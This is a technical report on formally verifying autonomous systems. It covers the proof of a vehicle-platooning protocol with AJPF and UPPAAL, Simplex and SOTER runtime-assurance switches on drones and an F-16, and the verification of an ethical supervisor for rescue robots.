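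In the model, opening a gap, closing a gap and moving up behind the vehicle ahead each take 5 to 15 seconds. The team took these figures from engineering analysis of the controllers, so the proof represents the control layer only as a set of delays. Each following vehicle has one automaton for the vehicle and its surroundings and another for its agent. The agent's automaton keeps the messages and commands but omits beliefs and goals. Another automaton represents the leader. If the leader receives no message from J in time, it orders the gap closed and can then handle the next request.

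For a leader and three followers, UPPAAL proved that:

- a vehicle has the agreement to join only if the vehicle making room has already reported its gap open;
- every request to join eventually leads to the opening of a gap, which closes again once the vehicle has joined;
- joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and leaving between 30 and 50.

The stated delays for the stages of joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds. Neither version of the paper accounts for the other 20 seconds, which may come from the model's time constraints on communication.

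These checks took less than 3 seconds. The journal version attributes the speed to the leader handling requests one at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events to explore. A leader that handled several requests at once would be harder to check as well as more dangerous. According to the journal version, the same check works for a platoon of any length if more copies of the vehicle model are added. However, each length needs its own run, because a pass with three followers does not show that a platoon with ten would pass.

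All the AJPF properties in the two versions concern a following vehicle, so the evidence about the manager layer comes from the timed model, not the leader's code.

### The theorem that joins the two results

For two vehicles, the theorem involves these parts:

| Part | Full version | Simplified version | What the simplification removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles and surroundings | V1, V2 (timed models) | V1′, V2′ | Clocks |
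| Communication | C (timed model) | C′ | Clocks |
| Agents | A1, A2 (the real programs) | A1′, A2′ | Beliefs, goals and intentions |

Let P be the agent properties, T the timing properties, and ∥ mean "running together with". The theorem has three premises:

- (a) V1′ ∥ A1 ∥ C′ satisfies P.
- (b) V2′ ∥ A2 ∥ C′ satisfies P.
- (c) V1 ∥ A1′ ∥ C ∥ A2′ ∥ V2 satisfies T.

AJPF establishes (a) and (b), and UPPAAL establishes (c). The conclusion is that the full system, V1 ∥ A1 ∥ C ∥ A2 ∥ V2, satisfies both P and T. The proof goes as follows:

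1. Removing clocks can only add behaviour. If a message must arrive within three seconds in C, it must merely arrive eventually in C′, so C′ allows everything that C allows and more. The same is true of the vehicles. Since P holds for the over-approximation in (a), it holds for V1 ∥ A1 ∥ C.
2. By the same argument, (b) shows that P holds for V2 ∥ A2 ∥ C.
3. Each property in P concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent, so it stays true when the two halves run together. The full system therefore satisfies P.
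4. The agent programs contain no clocks, and the proof treats their computing time as negligible. Replacing A1′ and A2′ with the real programs therefore changes nothing about the timing, and by (c) the full system satisfies T.

The argument is sound for safety properties, but for liveness properties it also requires that the timed system never gets stuck. This could happen if, for example, a deadline passes and no step is possible. The run would then stop before the required event happens, even if that event happens in every run of the untimed version. The published proofs don't cover this. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) later checked an extended timed model in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* and found that it could not deadlock.

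Dennis's overview applies the theorem to two of the results above. J never starts to change lane unless it believes it has the agreement, and a vehicle has the agreement only if the gap is open. Dennis concludes that J never starts to join unless the gap is open. The platoon needs this result, but the theorem alone does not establish it, because the agent property concerns J's belief that it has the agreement, while the timing property concerns actually having it. The proof must also assume that J believes it has the agreement only when the leader has sent one. This assumption plays the same role as correct sensors did for the rescue robot. Even then, "open" means that X has reported a gap to the leader, and the truth of that report depends on X's sensors and controllers.

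### Testing the conditions

The theorem applies only to properties that keep timing and belief in separate parts. "The manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes it has started" is allowed, because a separate tool can check each half. "Within five seconds the agent believes there is an obstacle" is not allowed, although a road vehicle might well need such a guarantee. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher gave the harder example of requiring at least an 80% probability that, within 30 seconds of being asked a question, a robot believes it has been asked and intends to reply. He said that researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics in much detail.

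Agent properties must also be local to one agent. To check that J believes it has the agreement only when the leader believes there is a gap, AJPF would have to run both agents' programs together, which is too slow. UPPAAL can't check this claim because its model has no beliefs. The restriction is tolerable for the joining protocol because the requirement splits naturally into one part about J's decision and another about the messages between vehicles.

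The third condition, that the simplified agents match the real ones, is less well supported. In 2016 the team built the timed model by hand. They then wrote formulas describing its behaviour without the timing, and verified that the agent code satisfied them. This is good evidence that the model matches the code, but the team wanted a stronger guarantee of completeness.

The journal version adds an algorithm that extracts the automaton from AJPF's search, which produced 1,396 states. The algorithm strips out internal beliefs, deletes states left empty and merges duplicates, leaving 174 states. Applying two further reductions repeatedly leaves 34. The team still made the final UPPAAL model by hand, partly because a single AJPF state can contain both a new belief and an action, which must be two separate steps in UPPAAL.

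Dennis's overview mentions that the simplified automaton leaves out edge cases, such as receiving an agreement that nobody asked for. Step 4 of the proof requires the simplified agent to have the same timing behaviour as the real one. If the real agent reaches one of the missing cases, UPPAAL's result does not cover what it does next.

The vehicle models are another weak point, since the theorem concerns V1 and V2, not actual cars. The team's first environment model reported success every time the agent requested a lane change. AJPF therefore never tried a failed change, so checking the agent's real code did not reveal that the agent had no plan for one. The team discovered this in a driving simulator and corrected both the model and the agent.

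The most serious omission is communication failure, since all the models assume that messages arrive reliably. Kamali and colleagues justify this by saying that a platoon with unreliable communication would dissolve, but the code they verified has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for keeping it safe during a temporary delay. When they added these two procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. The guarantee therefore depends on a fallback they had not been able to verify. Experience with the Remote Agent had already shown that lost messages are a realistic problem.

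### Larger agents and better models

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher suggested keeping agents small because verifying very large ones was likely to be infeasible. He hoped that 1,000 or even 100 logical rules could replace a network with 100,000 nodes. He also observed that a governor, which permits or blocks a robot's actions, is itself a kind of agent, so the same tools can check it.

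The 2018 paper shows the benefit of keeping the agent separate. It adds a controller for changing lanes, which the earlier work had left to the driver. A vehicle first claims a space in the next lane, much as a driver signals. It moves in only if no other vehicle has claimed or occupied the space, and otherwise gives up. With its clocks removed, the new controller exchanges only the same sequences of messages with the agent as before, so the old AJPF results still applied and the team didn't have to repeat those checks.

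UPPAAL confirmed the old time limits for a leader and four vehicles. An existing machine-checked proof then guaranteed that no two vehicles' safety zones overlap, where a zone includes the vehicle's stopping distance. That proof assumes that all vehicles, including those outside the platoon, keep their distance and follow the lane-changing rules, which is a large assumption on a motorway with human drivers.

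Other researchers have automated some of the modelling. *Model Checking of vGOAL* describes how to automatically translate single agents written in GOAL, another BDI language, into input for the model checkers Storm and PRISM. It also notes that the earlier approaches it reviews did not specifically address agents with many goals. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses AJPF to check an agent against a contract, so that the result can be combined with results about the robot's other parts. Scale remains a problem. In a similar rescue-rover example, Dennis notes that AJPF proved the agent's behaviour only for particular positions, while the contract covers positions in general.

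The faulty lane-change model has prompted a different remedy, which is to keep checking the environment assumptions while the system runs. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent for which the team assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. From a single description of these two assumptions, they generated both the environment for AJPF and a runtime monitor. The assumptions reduced the search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and the time from about 32 minutes to 8.

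To test the monitor, the team removed the part of the agent that overrode a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. The weakened agent still passed AJPF's check, because drivers in the check's environment never accelerated unsafely. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected that this assumption no longer held and issued a warning. Dennis leaves open what should happen next, but suggests logging the event, handing control to a human or switching to a fail-safe mode.

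## A drone: a verified switch over an unverified controller

Kamali and colleagues could check the platoon agent's code because the agent was small. But a flight controller may be a large neural network, or a supplier's product with no source code to inspect. The Simplex architecture is designed for controllers that nobody will verify. Engineers pair the unverified controller with a simpler one that they can verify, and add a decision module that switches to the simpler controller while it can still keep the system safe.

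A Simplex system reverses the strategy used for the platoon, where the team checked the agent's code but not its manager's. In a Simplex system, the decision module is the manager layer. Engineers verify this module and the backup controller so that they don't have to verify the agent.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrading control software while the system was running.

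### A sorting program that needs no trust

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while ComplexFastSort is fast but nobody has managed to verify it. The system runs the fast program first, through a verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. Without that restriction, the program could return an ordered list of the wrong items. The system then checks the order in a single pass. If the result is out of order, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

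Flying is harder because no quick test shows whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command leads to. The decision module accepts a command, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still recover from that state, and rejects it otherwise. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Engineers have more than 25 years of service as a reason to trust the simple controller, not a proof.

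The Remote Agent's off switch followed the same principle, with the ordinary flight software as its fallback. Monitors on language-model tool calls are a later, related design.

### How early to brake

The decision module has to switch to the backup controller early enough, and how early depends on how often it checks. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s straight towards a wall and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 10 m here. A decision module that monitored the drone continuously could switch as late as 10 m from the wall.

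A real module checks only once every Δ seconds. Between checks the unverified controller might do anything, and at worst it would accelerate towards the wall. The drone would then travel vΔ + aΔ²/2 before the next check, when its speed would be v + aΔ.

With a check every 0.1 s, the drone can travel 1 + 0.025 = 1.025 m and reach 10.5 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 10.5²/10 = 11.025 m, for a total of 12.05 m. The module must switch if the gap is smaller than that, because the next check could come too late.

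With a check every 0.5 s, the drone can travel up to 5 + 0.625 = 5.625 m and reach 12.5 m/s between checks. Stopping then takes 12.5²/10 = 15.625 m, so the switch must come at 5.625 + 15.625 = 21.25 m.

Adding the two distances gives a general formula for the gap:

v²/2a + 2vΔ + aΔ²

The middle term accounts for most of the increase. A longer wait adds distance because the drone flies for longer before braking starts and is going faster when it does. The only property of the unverified controller that the formula uses is the maximum acceleration it can command.

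### Two regions and a clock

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of reasoning into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a safe controller (the backup), a checking period Δ, and tests for when to switch in each direction. SOTER's compiler generates the decision module from these inputs.

The framework uses two regions of states, one inside the other. A state includes the drone's speed as well as its position. The outer region, S, contains the safe states. In the braking example, these are the states in which the gap is at least v²/2a. A drone can be outside S before it touches a wall, because at 10 m/s and 1 m from the wall a crash is already unavoidable. The inner region, S⁺, contains states safe enough to return control to the advanced controller.

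The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- **P1:** The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often. They also send their commands through the same channels, so either can replace the other.
- **P2a:** From any state in S, the backup keeps the drone in S forever.
- **P2b:** From any state in S, the backup eventually brings the drone to a point from which it stays in S⁺ for at least Δ.
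- **P3:** From any state in S⁺, no controller whatsoever can take the drone out of S within 2Δ.

P2a is a safety property and P2b is a liveness property. A backup that only brakes fails P2b, because the drone might stop a centimetre from the wall and stay there forever. With a check every 0.1 s, the backup would have to move the drone to at least 0.2 m from the wall.

At each check, the decision module switches from the backup to the advanced controller if the drone is in S⁺. It switches from the advanced controller to the backup if some sequence of commands could take the drone out of S within 2Δ. Otherwise it leaves the current controller in charge.

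The rule looks two periods ahead because the backup runs on its own clock. One period may pass before the next check, and up to one more before the backup issues its first command. The figures of 12.05 m and 21.25 m assumed that the backup brakes at the very moment of the check. To apply SOTER's more cautious rule to the same drone, replace Δ with 2Δ in the formula:

| Time between checks | Gap if the backup acts at once | Gap under SOTER's rule |
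| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 12.05 m | 14.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 21.25 m | 35 m |

### Why the drone never leaves the safe region

Let Reach(s, any, t) be the set of all states that the drone could enter within t seconds of state s under any controller at all. The proof shows that the following invariant holds at every moment:

(backup in charge and s is in S) or (advanced controller in charge and Reach(s, any, Δ) lies within S)

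Reach includes the current state, so either half of the invariant puts the drone in S. SOTER starts with the backup in charge, so the invariant holds at the start as long as the drone begins in S. Now suppose that it has held up to some check. There are four possibilities:

1. The backup is in charge and stays in charge. By P2a, the drone remains in S.
2. The backup hands over to the advanced controller. The drone must be in S⁺, so by P3 nothing can take it out of S within 2Δ. At every moment up to the next check, at least Δ of that time is left, which is what the invariant requires.
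3. The advanced controller is in charge and stays in charge. The check has just established that nothing can take the drone out of S within 2Δ, so again at least Δ is left at every moment up to the next check.
4. The advanced controller hands over to the backup. The check has found that the drone could leave S within 2Δ. However, the invariant held just before the check, so the drone can't leave S within Δ. By P1, the backup issues a command within that time, while the drone is still in S, and from then on P2a keeps it there.

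The invariant therefore holds until the next check, and by induction it always holds. The proof doesn't use P2b, so a module that failed P2b would still keep the drone safe, but it might never return control to the advanced controller.

The proof also assumes nothing about how the advanced controller works. The controller can be a neural network or a program full of bugs, as long as its commands belong to the set that the engineers allowed for. But establishing P2a and P3 requires detailed knowledge of the physics. The platoon's timed model could represent the vehicles' controllers as a few delays, whereas here the engineers have to calculate where the drone can go. Desai and colleagues use existing tools for this work. FaSTrack constructs a backup controller with the required properties, and the Level-Set Toolbox calculates which states the drone can reach.

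### Three switches on one drone

Their test case is a drone that patrols a city. Its software has a planner, which computes waypoints, and a motion controller, which flies the drone from one waypoint to the next. In this report's terms, the planner belongs to the agent layer and the motion controller to the control layer. The planner came from a third-party library, and the team planted bugs in it so that some of its routes ran through obstacles. The motion controller came with the drone's autopilot. It was fast, but it overshot corners and could hit buildings.

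The team put one SOTER module around the planner and another around the motion controller. A third protects the battery. Its backup is a planner that lands the drone, and it takes over when

charge now − most the drone could use in 2Δ < charge needed to land from its maximum height

The advanced controller gets control back once the battery is above 85%.

Desai and colleagues define the battery's safe region as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this definition breaks P2a, because a drone high in the air with 1% charge may not be able to land. The switching rule compensates by reserving enough charge for the landing. A proof should therefore use the set of states with enough charge to land.

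A composition theorem guarantees that all the modules' invariants hold at once if each module satisfies the conditions and no two modules share components or send commands through the same channel. The argument resembles the one for over-approximations, because each module's proof already allows the rest of the system to behave in any way, and adding the other modules only rules out some of that behaviour.

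The battery module complicates this. Its backup produces a landing plan, but the motion controller has to fly it. If the motion controller could do anything, it might not follow the plan, and no reserve of charge would be enough. The battery result therefore needs a contract in which the motion module guarantees that the drone will land within a certain time. Desai and colleagues recognise the general problem that when one module switches to its backup, another may need to switch too, but they leave such coordination to future work.

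Modules that share a channel are harder still. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System and tested it on two simulated delivery robots. Each robot has monitors for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low battery, and each monitor has its own backup. Only one backup can control the robot if two monitors raise an alarm at once, so the team ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. The collision backup makes one robot wait for the other, so a robot that is low on charge could run down its battery while waiting. The composition theorem doesn't cover this arrangement. The team planned to replace the manual ranking with a more systematic method.

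### 104 hours of simulated flight

Desai and colleagues ran the code on a real drone as well as in simulation. They timed flights around four points to measure how much the switch slowed the drone. With the autopilot's own controller, the drone took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup and 14 seconds with the decision module switching between the two.

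The main stress test ran only in simulation, where the drone flew about 1,505 km between random points over 104 hours. The advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. Backups took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times.

In every crash the decision module had switched, but the computer didn't run the backup in time. The team had used an ordinary operating system's timers, which don't guarantee when a program will run. P1 was therefore false on that computer, and case 4 of the proof failed. Sha had listed this requirement in 2008 as "timeliness", alongside protecting the verified parts from faults in the unverified ones. SOTER also includes a tool that searches the orders in which components can run, much as Spin does, but it explores only schedules that respect the stated timing limits, so it could not have found these crashes.

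If the 109 takeovers exclude the crashes, as the description suggests, the backup took over too late in 34 of 143 emergencies, or nearly a quarter. One crash every three hours would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees timing, would prevent such crashes. This is plausible because the crashes had a single cause, but the team hadn't yet tried it. They also give no crash count for the same flights without the switch, so the test doesn't show how much safer the switch made the drone. The conditions were also easy, with no wind and fixed obstacles that the drone knew in advance.

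### Handing control back

A decision module that switches early leaves much of the advanced controller's capability unused. In the braking example with a check every 0.5 s, the backup takes over at 35 m, although the drone needs only 10 m to stop. Shivakumar and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated drone that checked its upcoming waypoints for nearby walls. The drone kept further from the walls when it checked two waypoints ahead instead of one.

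Returning control too soon can make the drone fly in jerks, even if it stays safe. In the flights above, Desai and colleagues made S⁺ as large as P3 permits, so the switch hands control back at the same boundary where it takes it away. Suppose that the drone in the braking example, with a check every 0.1 s, has just come within 14.2 m of the wall and starts to brake. A tenth of a second later it is flying at 9.5 m/s with a gap of 13.2 m. At that speed the rule requires only 13.0 m, so the advanced controller gets control back. If that controller accelerates towards the wall again, the backup takes over at the next check. A smaller S⁺ prevents this, but the drone then spends more time under the slow backup. In SOTER, the programmer chooses both S⁺ and Δ.

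Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use different boundaries for switching to the backup and switching back. Their robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of the path. The backup takes over when the robot is about to leave the region from which it can recover, and gives up control only when the robot is in a much smaller region around the path. They tried shrinking the smaller region by 10% or 20% as a further precaution against rapid switching, but this made no systematic difference.

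To reduce early takeovers, Jäger and colleagues give the robot two backups. One is slower but can recover from a wider range of states, and the other returns to the path faster. In simulation with both backups, the advanced controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower backup and 0.39 m with only the faster one. The gain is small, but recovery was also quicker on average than with the slower backup alone.

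Another solution is to avoid a sudden switch altogether. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. The proof of safety therefore works for any pilot. Jäger and colleagues are wary of such mixtures because conflicting commands can cancel out. If the pilot steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average may be straight ahead. The proof rules out a crash in the model, since the backup's share keeps growing as the aircraft gets closer to the obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth flight.

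Singletary and colleagues tested the method in September 2024 on a modified F-16, the type of jet that an automatic system had saved over Arizona in 2016. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the geofence. Near the lower limit, however, it bobbed gently as λ fluctuated, and the system began to intervene relatively far from that limit. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

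### From the model to the machine

The F-16 did exceed one limit. The system capped the commanded g-force at 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the cap by fractions of a g. In the model, the aircraft approaches a commanded value smoothly without overshooting, but the real actuators are more complicated. A small extra margin would have solved the problem, but choosing it required knowing the size of the error.

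Jäger and colleagues measured how much such errors can matter. They first simulated their robot with the equations they had used to calculate the safe regions. The decision module looked one control step, or 0.05 s, ahead. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. When they added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, it strayed by up to 3.3 m. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed by more than 11 m.

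The remedy was to look more steps ahead. Ten steps were enough in the more realistic simulation, but on the real robot the version with two backups still exceeded the limit in two of its three tests, reaching 1.04 m and 1.11 m. With fifteen steps, the robot stayed within 0.69 m in every test. The final trial used twelve steps on an urban track, with a neural network as the advanced controller, and the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m.

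These results are encouraging, but the number of steps came from trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as on the proof. Jäger and colleagues want to add wheel slip and actuator delays to the verified model so that they can calculate the margin instead of tuning it. Timing looks less worrying than it was for SOTER. Over 81,749 decisions, the module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control period. The longest measured time is not a proven upper limit, however, and the team calls for a formal timing analysis.

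The decision module also needs the drone's position. SOTER assumes that the position and speed estimates are accurate within stated bounds. If the estimate of the gap may be wrong by up to 3 m, the module can switch 3 m earlier, but no margin is large enough for an error without a known limit. An error in a shared sensor is especially dangerous because it can give the advanced controller and the decision module wrong data at once. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), running several copies of a component gives poor protection against the correlated faults common in learned components, and using different algorithms or types of sensor works better. The paper applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a simple verified method can back up a learned one. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds power, processors, memory and communication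 to the shared parts that a safety case must examine.

Finally, P2a requires a backup that can keep the machine safe forever, which is easiest for a machine that can stop. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so its backup must eventually land it somewhere clear. The F-16 can't stop, and its backup is a level 180-degree turn. Singletary and colleagues use that manoeuvre to work out which states are safe. The computer predicts the whole turn from the current state. That state counts as safe if the predicted path stays within every limit and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe.

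A poor fallback makes the safe region small, and the advanced controller can't use states outside it, even those it would have handled well. Even a good fallback protects only the properties written into S. For example, a car can obey every motion limit and still drive to the wrong place. In simulated driving tests with faulty high-level commands, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* found that safety checks on the vehicle's motion alone did not keep the mission correct.

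### Aviation rules in 2025 and 2026

ASTM's aviation standard for this approach, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function when it is designed. The standard also covers off-the-shelf functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. An earlier version applied to unmanned aircraft, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. The title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft systems in general, and ASTM's 2026 volume still lists that edition.

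European regulators are working on requirements for the AI itself. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will at first limit how critical an AI system's role may be, and that safety-related AI systems may not keep learning in service. The ban on learning would matter less in a pure Simplex design, because the proof still holds when the advanced controller changes, as long as its possible commands stay the same.

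The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing joint guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has also scheduled a separate study of what the guidelines lack for controllers that learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

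## A robot with an ethical supervisor: checking the manager's own reasoning

A Simplex decision module only has to work out whether the machine can still get back to safety, but other supervisors have to weigh one harm against another. For example, if a person is walking towards a hole and a robot could stop them by getting in their way, a supervisor that forbids collisions would keep the robot clear and let the person fall. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots whose supervisor can choose to collide with the person instead. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who had also worked on the platoon, joined him to verify how the supervisor chooses.

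An ethical supervisor can fail because it doesn't follow its own rules, because its predictions are wrong, or because the rules are bad. The proofs cover only whether it follows its rules.

### Scoring what might happen

In Winfield's design, called a consequence engine, the supervisor simulates each action open to the robot, including how the people nearby would move. It scores the outcome for everyone involved, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the supervisor allows any safe action. Otherwise it picks the action with the least bad outcome for them. When a person is walking toward a hole, blocking their path scores 4 and staying clear scores 10, so the robot blocks the path.

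*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises the first trials, in which small e-puck robots played every role, including the people. When one "person" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The e-puck program was hard to verify because it mixed ethics with ordinary route choice. It ranked actions by a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot and danger to people. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the supervisor as a separate program with explicit priorities:

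1. Simulate every available action and record the outcomes for humans and for the robot.
2. Keep only the actions with the lowest total score for humans.
3. Of those, keep only the actions with the lowest total score for the robot.

Ordinary software then picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal. Progress toward the goal can therefore never outweigh harm to a person, whereas in a weighted sum it could, depending on the weights.

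### The 2015 proofs and probabilities

The team checked this program in isolation, using AJPF, the model checker from the platoon work. They gave it four abstract actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. AJPF proved properties such as these:

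- If the program selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the person or the robot in the hole, or involve the person in a collision.

They also placed the supervisor in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle and contained a robot and two people. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove a weaker claim for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that they have fallen in.

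To find out how likely each person was to fall, the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker for systems with random steps. AJPF can find a run that ends in a fall, while PRISM can also calculate how likely such runs are. The first person never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875.

The weaker claim holds even for a person who falls in nearly three-quarters of runs. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, so when both people then walked towards the hole at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second person. The robot had no safe path, so the claim held without a rescue. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this was an accident of the set-up.

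The probabilities are also far from the experimental ones. On the grid, at least one person stayed out of the hole in every run, and both did in about 28% of runs. For the e-pucks, the figures were 58% and 9%. The team mainly blames the crude grid, which the robot can cross in a single step. PRISM's figures are exact for the grid but do not measure how well the real robot performs.

### One rescue, step by step

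A supervisor that only evaluates proposals can't order a rescue unless the controller has proposed it. The e-puck's controller therefore had to offer every square of its small arena as a possible destination, which would be impractical in most real settings. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a second version, on small humanoid robots called NAOs, that simulated only a sample of the options.

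In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave the supervisor its own planner, which produces rescue options when everything the controller proposes would leave a person in danger. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as its rules. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others.

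In one experiment, a NAO played a person walking towards a dangerous object, A. The robot with the supervisor was heading for a safe object, B. About once a second, its supervisor went through these steps:

1. It extended the person's direction of travel in a straight line and took the object nearest to that line, A, as their destination.
2. It simulated the controller's two proposals, going to A and going to B. In both cases the person would come within 1.5 m of the danger, closer than the rules allowed.
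3. The planner therefore added three points on the person's path. The first was the earliest at which the robot could intercept them, and the others lay further along.
4. In simulation, only the two earlier points kept the person far enough from A.
5. Both would bring the robot itself too close to A. Nobody had given it an order, so self-protection decided between them, and the supervisor chose the earliest point because it was further from A.

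The person stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The supervisor then judged the person safe, and the robot went on to B.

The simulated walking times were inaccurate, so the robot approached from the side instead of waiting on the path. Frequent replanning compensated for the error. In another experiment, the team added a low-priority rule favouring longer waiting times at the meeting point and reduced the safety distance to 1 m so that the rule could affect the choice. The supervisor then chose the middle point, and the robot met the person on the path. The paper reports one trial of each experiment, which the team describes as representative of several.

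### Checking the rules that ran on the robot

The program verified in 2015 was a reconstruction that had never controlled the e-pucks. In 2019 the team wrote the decision rules in the NAO's Python software in the belief-desire-intention style and translated them automatically into a model for AJPF.

These rules compare tasks two at a time, first by how close the person would come to danger, then by how close the robot would get to where it was ordered to go, and then by the danger to the robot. Walking distance or waiting time breaks any remaining tie. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both are good enough, for example if both keep the person more than 1.5 m from danger. The supervisor selects the task that beats all the others.

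Instead of real measurements, AJPF tried every possible result of each comparison. It proved a version of each law for the selected task and any alternative:

- **First law:** Either the selected task keeps the person out of significant danger, or the alternative would put them in greater danger.
- **Second law:** If the alternative would bring the robot closer to where it was ordered to go, it would also put the person in more danger.
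- **Third law:** If the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either put the person in more danger or leave the robot much further from where it was ordered to go.

This list follows the paper's wording rather than its printed formulas, which use the sign for "preferable" in both directions. That may be only a slip in the write-up, but proving a formula is of little use if it doesn't express the intended law.

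With two tasks, each check took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states, but with three the team gave up after a week. Many of the combinations were impossible, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. In such a circle no task beats all the others, so the supervisor selects nothing. AJPF quickly found a case like this when the team tried to prove that the supervisor eventually selects some task.

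The team then assumed that comparisons between tasks never form a circle. With circles ruled out, all the properties held, although checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours and 1.7 million states. The assumption is reasonable because treating all distances above 1.5 m as equal is the same as reducing them to 1.5 m before comparing, and comparisons between ordinary numbers can't form a circle. The team also assumed that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value on any measure, since a complete tie would also leave the supervisor without a winner.

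Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue, the supervisor compared five tasks, two from the controller and three from the planner. This difference probably doesn't matter for the laws themselves, since each law concerns only the selected task and one alternative, and the selected task must beat each alternative separately. However, this is an argument by hand, and AJPF did not check the case with five tasks.

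AJPF also checked a model of the Python rules, not the running code. The translation accepts only a restricted form of Python and treats the rest of the software as part of the environment. For full assurance, the team recommends building a model checker that works directly on Python.

### When the simulation is wrong

The proofs do not cover whether the supervisor's predictions are accurate. If the simulation wrongly shows the person stopping in time, the supervisor can obey all three laws and still let the person walk into danger. Bremner and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that although nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, it is possible to show that it acts "for the right reasons".

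Their simulation assumes that people walk straight towards an object, don't know which objects are dangerous, and stop when a robot comes within half a metre. The experiments barely tested these assumptions, because the "person" was a robot that the team had programmed to walk to an object and stop in this way. A real person might step around an approaching robot instead of stopping.

The team argues that a simulation needs to be only as accurate as its setting requires. In the rescue, the supervisor tried to keep the person 1.5 m from an object that counted as dangerous within 1 m, which left half a metre for errors. That margin helps with small errors in position or timing, but not with a wrong guess about where someone is going. The team proposes better models of human decisions as future work.

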